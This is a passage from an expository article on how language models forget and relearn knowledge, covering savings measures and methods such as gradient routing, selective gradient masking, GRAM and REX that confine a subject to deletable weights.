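How easily a model relearns a forgotten language may also depend on how long it trained without that language. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small text model on English and French, then on English alone. Within 100 steps of the English-only training, the model almost stopped writing French. If they brought French back by then, the model recovered it immediately, but after longer training on English it relearned French much less readily.

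They examined this more closely in a model that had learned an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. They trained it on text that used only half of the rules, then brought the others back. The longer the restricted training had lasted, the longer relearning took. Relearning began to slow while the model's internal representations of the missing rules were still intact, because continued training kept lowering the probability the model gave those rules, and relearning first had to reverse that. For the simplest level, relearning always took longer than learning in a network with random weights. For the other three it was faster at first, but after the longest restricted training only the top level kept an advantage. These relearning times come from a single run, but they show that a network can keep a usable trace of what it learned and still relearn it no faster than an untrained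 network would learn it.

### Correcting for what the model still knows

Savings can mislead in the other direction if a model hasn't completely forgotten the material and so starts relearning ahead of the control. Zhou addressed this in the October 2026 study of invented facts. For example, the learned version trained on the sentence "Myrorak's element is zoridium", while the control trained on Myrorak's registry code and on another character whose element was zoridium. Each fact was learned in one run and served as a control in another, so differences in difficulty between facts cancelled out.

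After training on unrelated facts, the learned version was still ahead. Zhou measured this with the log-odds of the right answer,

$$L=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right answer as a share of the total for eight possible answers. To remove the head start, Zhou subtracted each version's own starting value and compared only the gains:

$$S=\text{average of }\bigl[L_{\text{learned}}(u)-L_{\text{learned}}(0)\bigr]-\bigl[L_{\text{control}}(u)-L_{\text{control}}(0)\bigr],$$

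where $u$ is the number of relearning updates and the average covers $u=1,2,4,8$ and 16.

Suppose the control starts at −1.4 and averages 0.6 during relearning, while the learned version starts at −1.0 and averages 1.2. The learned version is 0.6 ahead during relearning, but it was already 0.4 ahead at the start, so the savings are 0.2. In the actual experiment, the learned version also began about 0.4 ahead, and the savings averaged 0.177 over three runs, with a confidence interval above zero in each.

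Subtraction isn't a complete correction, because the starting level can also affect how much a model is able to gain. Before the unrelated training, when the learned version still knew the facts, the same formula gave savings of −4.89. That version could barely improve, while the control had everything to learn. Zhou therefore also fitted a line across the facts,

$$s_i=a+b\,d_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the savings on fact $i$ and $d_i$ is the learned version's lead on it before relearning. The intercept $a$ estimates the savings on a fact with no lead. It was positive in all three runs, and in two of them it was higher than the uncorrected savings. A second method, which compared gains from equal starting levels, gave 0.22 to 0.26. Both methods are less reliable if the two versions seldom started level, since they then have to extrapolate.

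The savings of about 18% mentioned earlier do not include these corrections. That figure is based on the number of updates each version needed to give the right answer a probability of 0.9, so it includes the head start. The learned version needed 0.69 fewer updates than the control, and Zhou divided this difference by the 3.7 to 4 updates that entirely new facts took. The 14.3% figure for German is also based on the number of steps to a fixed threshold. Its head start was probably small, because German accuracy had fallen close to guessing, but that accuracy was measured with the old decoder rather than with the models at the start of relearning.

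Zhou also tried to remove the head start by making the model forget completely. Training on wrong answers with larger steps reduced the head start to about 0.09, but only because it damaged the model so badly that both versions answered at chance.

Zhou therefore limits the claim to partly forgotten pairings in one 1.5-billion-parameter model with one training method, and makes no claim about where the model stored them. However, the design would suit exchanging layers between the learned and control versions. Both started from the same trained model, so their layers would probably still work together without the adaptation that complicates the speech result.

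## Training a model to keep a subject in chosen weights

The researchers had to search for the speech models' traces of German, but training can fix in advance where a model stores information. Boglioni and colleagues confined invented personal data to masks this way to test unlearning methods. Others have made a whole subject removable by letting text about it change only designated weights, which they delete when training ends.

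### One masked update

After each example, ordinary training works backwards from the error $L$ at the output, calculating how much a small change in each part of the network would change the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) altered this step. For a part $a$ that feeds into parts $b$, they calculate

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial a}=\sum_b \alpha_{ab}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial a},$$

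where the mask value $\alpha_{ab}$ can differ from one example to the next. If every mask value is 1, this is ordinary training. A value of 0 stops the error from passing back along that connection, so nothing behind it learns from the example by that route. The masks don't affect the prediction itself, which still uses the whole network.

Suppose a network has one input, $x=1$, and two neurons. Neuron A is the designated neuron, and neuron B stands for the rest of the network. Their incoming weights are 1 and 2, so their activations are 1 and 2. Their outgoing weights are 0.1 and 0.2, so the output is $0.1\times1+0.2\times2=0.5$. The training example is about the subject to be confined, and the correct output is 1.5. If the error is half the squared difference and the step size is 0.1, an ordinary update raises the outgoing weights by 0.1 and 0.2 and the incoming weights by 0.01 and 0.02.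 The table shows what happens if only some of these changes are applied.

| Weights that may change | Output after the update | Output after deleting A |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| All except B's incoming weight | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Only A's two weights | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Before the update, B alone would have given 0.40, so in the last row, deleting A removes everything the model learned from the example. In the middle row, the mask blocks the error at B's activation, but the update still changes B's outgoing weight, which comes after that point. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) identifies this leak in the original version of gradient routing, which masked activations, and closes it by masking the weight changes instead.

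The last row also shows a drawback of strict masking. The output moved only a tenth of the way to the right answer because one neuron had to do all the learning.

### Stories without trees

Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove a subject from a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed the words most typical of these stories to the added neurons. For the most typical words, they set the mask on the original neurons in those layers to −0.75, which trained those neurons away from the words instead of freezing the neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly retrained the model on 64 other stories to repair it.

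They also trained a control with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting its extra neurons had almost no effect, so the damage to tree stories in the first model came from the routing, not from the loss of 320 neurons.

The relearning results were less clear. When every tree story was labelled, a model never trained on tree stories resisted retraining best. Retraining on 64 tree stories undid most of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method. After the same retraining, the routed model had a higher loss on tree stories than the RMU model, but it was also worse at stories in general. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for this, the two models resisted retraining about equally well.

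Next, they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on web text and biology papers. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons and kept them off while repairing the model on general web text and retraining it on two of the biology papers. The table shows the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability.

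| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology papers, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion itself raised the loss on general text more than the loss on biology, so it was not specific to biology. Biology was the more damaged of the two only after the repair, when the typical probability of the correct token was about 17% lower than at the start for biology papers and 3% lower for general text. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens barely changes these figures, so the model had lost more than a few words.

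Some of the gap might have appeared without any routing. The repair used almost entirely general web text, so performance on general text had the best chance to recover. For this larger model, Cloud and colleagues do not report a control trained without routing and then put through the same deletion and repair.

### Where unlabelled text goes

Routing is more useful when only some of the text about a subject is labelled, since fully labelled text could be left out of training. Documents that a filter misses can affect weights throughout the network. In a routed model, the designated weights may take up much of what is learned from those documents, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they labelled only some of the tree stories, the routed model retained less about trees than a model trained on filtered stories, both before and after retraining, but it performed worse on other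 stories.

The two-neuron network shows how absorption could work. If labelled examples have already strengthened A until the output is 1.4, an unlabelled example on the same subject leaves an error of only 0.1. Because the error is so small, B's outgoing weight rises by 0.02 instead of 0.2, even though no mask is applied.

This can happen only if A is active on the unlabelled example. Evidence for this comes from a comparison with DEMix, an older method that gives each kind of text its own block of neurons. DEMix treats an unlabelled tree story as ordinary text and switches the tree block off. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, deleting that block made the model forget trees only when every tree story had a label.

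Another of their experiments suggests that absorption can extend beyond the labelled material. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the single token "California" to one position in the vector that passes between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because language models tend to give related words similar vectors anyway, so a position shaped only by "California" would probably still align somewhat with "Oregon".

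Shilov and colleagues built their method, selective gradient masking, around incomplete labels. It sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | All | Designated only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |
| Labelled as something else | All except designated | All except designated |

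The last rule trains the model to work without the designated weights, which should prevent the general collapse that followed deletion in the 0.7-billion-parameter model. If other text is mislabelled as being about the subject, it changes only the designated weights, so whatever the model learned from it is lost when they are deleted. Text about the subject that ends up in the unlabelled group can change any weight, and only absorption limits how much knowledge of the subject is stored outside the designated weights.

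To measure the leak, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They defined leakage as

$$\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}} .$$

With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of these two numbers, 0.007, compared with 1 by definition for a filter. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

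These figures may be too low. Deletion can make a model assign unreasonably small probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the model's final scores, but not in the leakage calculation. Spanish is also an easy subject to separate from English, because so many of its words are different.

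Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring the size of the gradients that unmasked examples produced in each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly affected the designated weights, as absorption predicts, but both languages produced gradients of similar size in the other weights. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. They used a model trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows which weights unlabelled text would affect once the weights have specialised, not how a model with missing labels reaches that state.

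### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In their most realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment (the strict filter).

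Each loss was converted into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general subjects because they were trained on more general text with the same amount of computation. Masking slightly reduced performance on general subjects. It reduced performance on the related subjects much more, though less than the strict filter did. Some loss on related subjects is inevitable, since even the weak filter, which kept every article on medicine and chemistry, had a penalty of 7% there. Results were similar when the researchers removed military history instead of biology.

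They then retrained each model on a half-and-half mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The weak-filter model is only an approximate never-trained control, because other articles still contain some biology. The savings measured against it are 85% after RMU and slightly negative after masking and deletion. By this measure, RMU left most of what had made biology easy to relearn, while deleting the designated weights left almost none of it.

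General damage could also slow relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when they were about as good at general subjects as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weak-filter model. However, its loss on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that deletion had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

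The masked model had never learned much biology. Its compute penalty on the subject was 85% even with its designated weights in place, so this comparison doesn't show that deletion removed a well-learned subject. The two-neuron example showed the same slow learning on a smaller scale. Slow relearning may therefore be due as much to masking, which kept biology out of the other weights, as to the deletion. A looser version, with more designated neurons and fewer masks, learned biology much better (a penalty of 30%) and still lost most of it on deletion (88%), but Shilov and colleagues report no relearning test for it.

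They also report no control that removes the same number of neurons and heads at random, so it is unclear how much of the damage to related and general subjects comes simply from removing that many.

### Larger models in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of weak learning with a method called GRAM, which adds a small block of neurons to each layer for every subject. Text about a subject always trains that subject's block, and in 30% to 50% of batches, depending on the experiment, it also trains the shared weights. Deleting a block removes its subject, so one model can have several removable subjects.

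The compute ratio measures a model's performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. The table shows results for a 26-million-parameter model with four removable story topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The LoRA model first learned from filtered data, then learned each topic in separate added weights.

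| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With the block for a topic, the GRAM model predicted text on that topic almost as well as an ordinary model. Once the block was removed, it matched a model trained without the topic, both before and after retraining. This is better evidence of removal than the Wikipedia result because the model had clearly learned what it lost. The ratio for a removed topic is still 0.77 because most of what helps to predict one children's story also helps with the others. Filtering the topic out of the training data gives nearly the same figure.

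The pattern held in a model with 800 million parameters and removable blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA. Absorption would explain this, but they say nobody has tested that explanation directly in GRAM.

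With complete labels, LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter model. Teaching the subject last, with all the earlier weights frozen, can therefore be enough to confine it without masks.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and on removed subjects both fell further behind an ordinary model as size increased. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. The retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would bring partial recovery even in filtered models.

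*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), a concurrent paper, uses sparse masks to confine many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

### Moving a subject after ordinary training

All of these models trained under the masks from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead began with finished mixture-of-experts models, including one with 35 billion parameters, whose ordinary training had not confined hazardous knowledge to chosen weights. Their method, REX, copies the experts that the router favours for hazardous text over general text, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts. The researchers then delete the copies.

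In the 35-billion-parameter model, deletion lowered the score on the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used by 48.4 percentage points, and the general knowledge score by less than 3. The researchers then cleaned up the remaining weights with a light version of RMU. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of standard data, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, which is below the 46% that a model can get by always choosing the longest answer. The score of a model unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

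That is a large difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. The cleanup also changed the remaining weights. And in REX, the researchers fine-tune the model with the removable experts attached, then delete them again. Those experts could have taken up any hazardous knowledge the fine-tuning revived, whereas the RMU model had no removable part. Fine-tuning the model after permanently deleting the experts would match the Wikipedia test more closely.

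REX also gives some indication of where ordinary training had stored the knowledge. Jin and colleagues needed the cleanup because some of the knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts of the model that the relocation had not changed. So the experts that the router favoured for hazardous text were not the only place that held it, or the relocation did not move all of it out of them.

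The models trained under masks provide even less evidence about where ordinary training stores concepts, because the masks determined where the models stored information about trees, Spanish or virology. Cloud and colleagues' control model, trained without routing, confirms that the added neurons had no special role in representing trees, but it can't show whether that model kept trees in a few other neurons or spread them over thousands.
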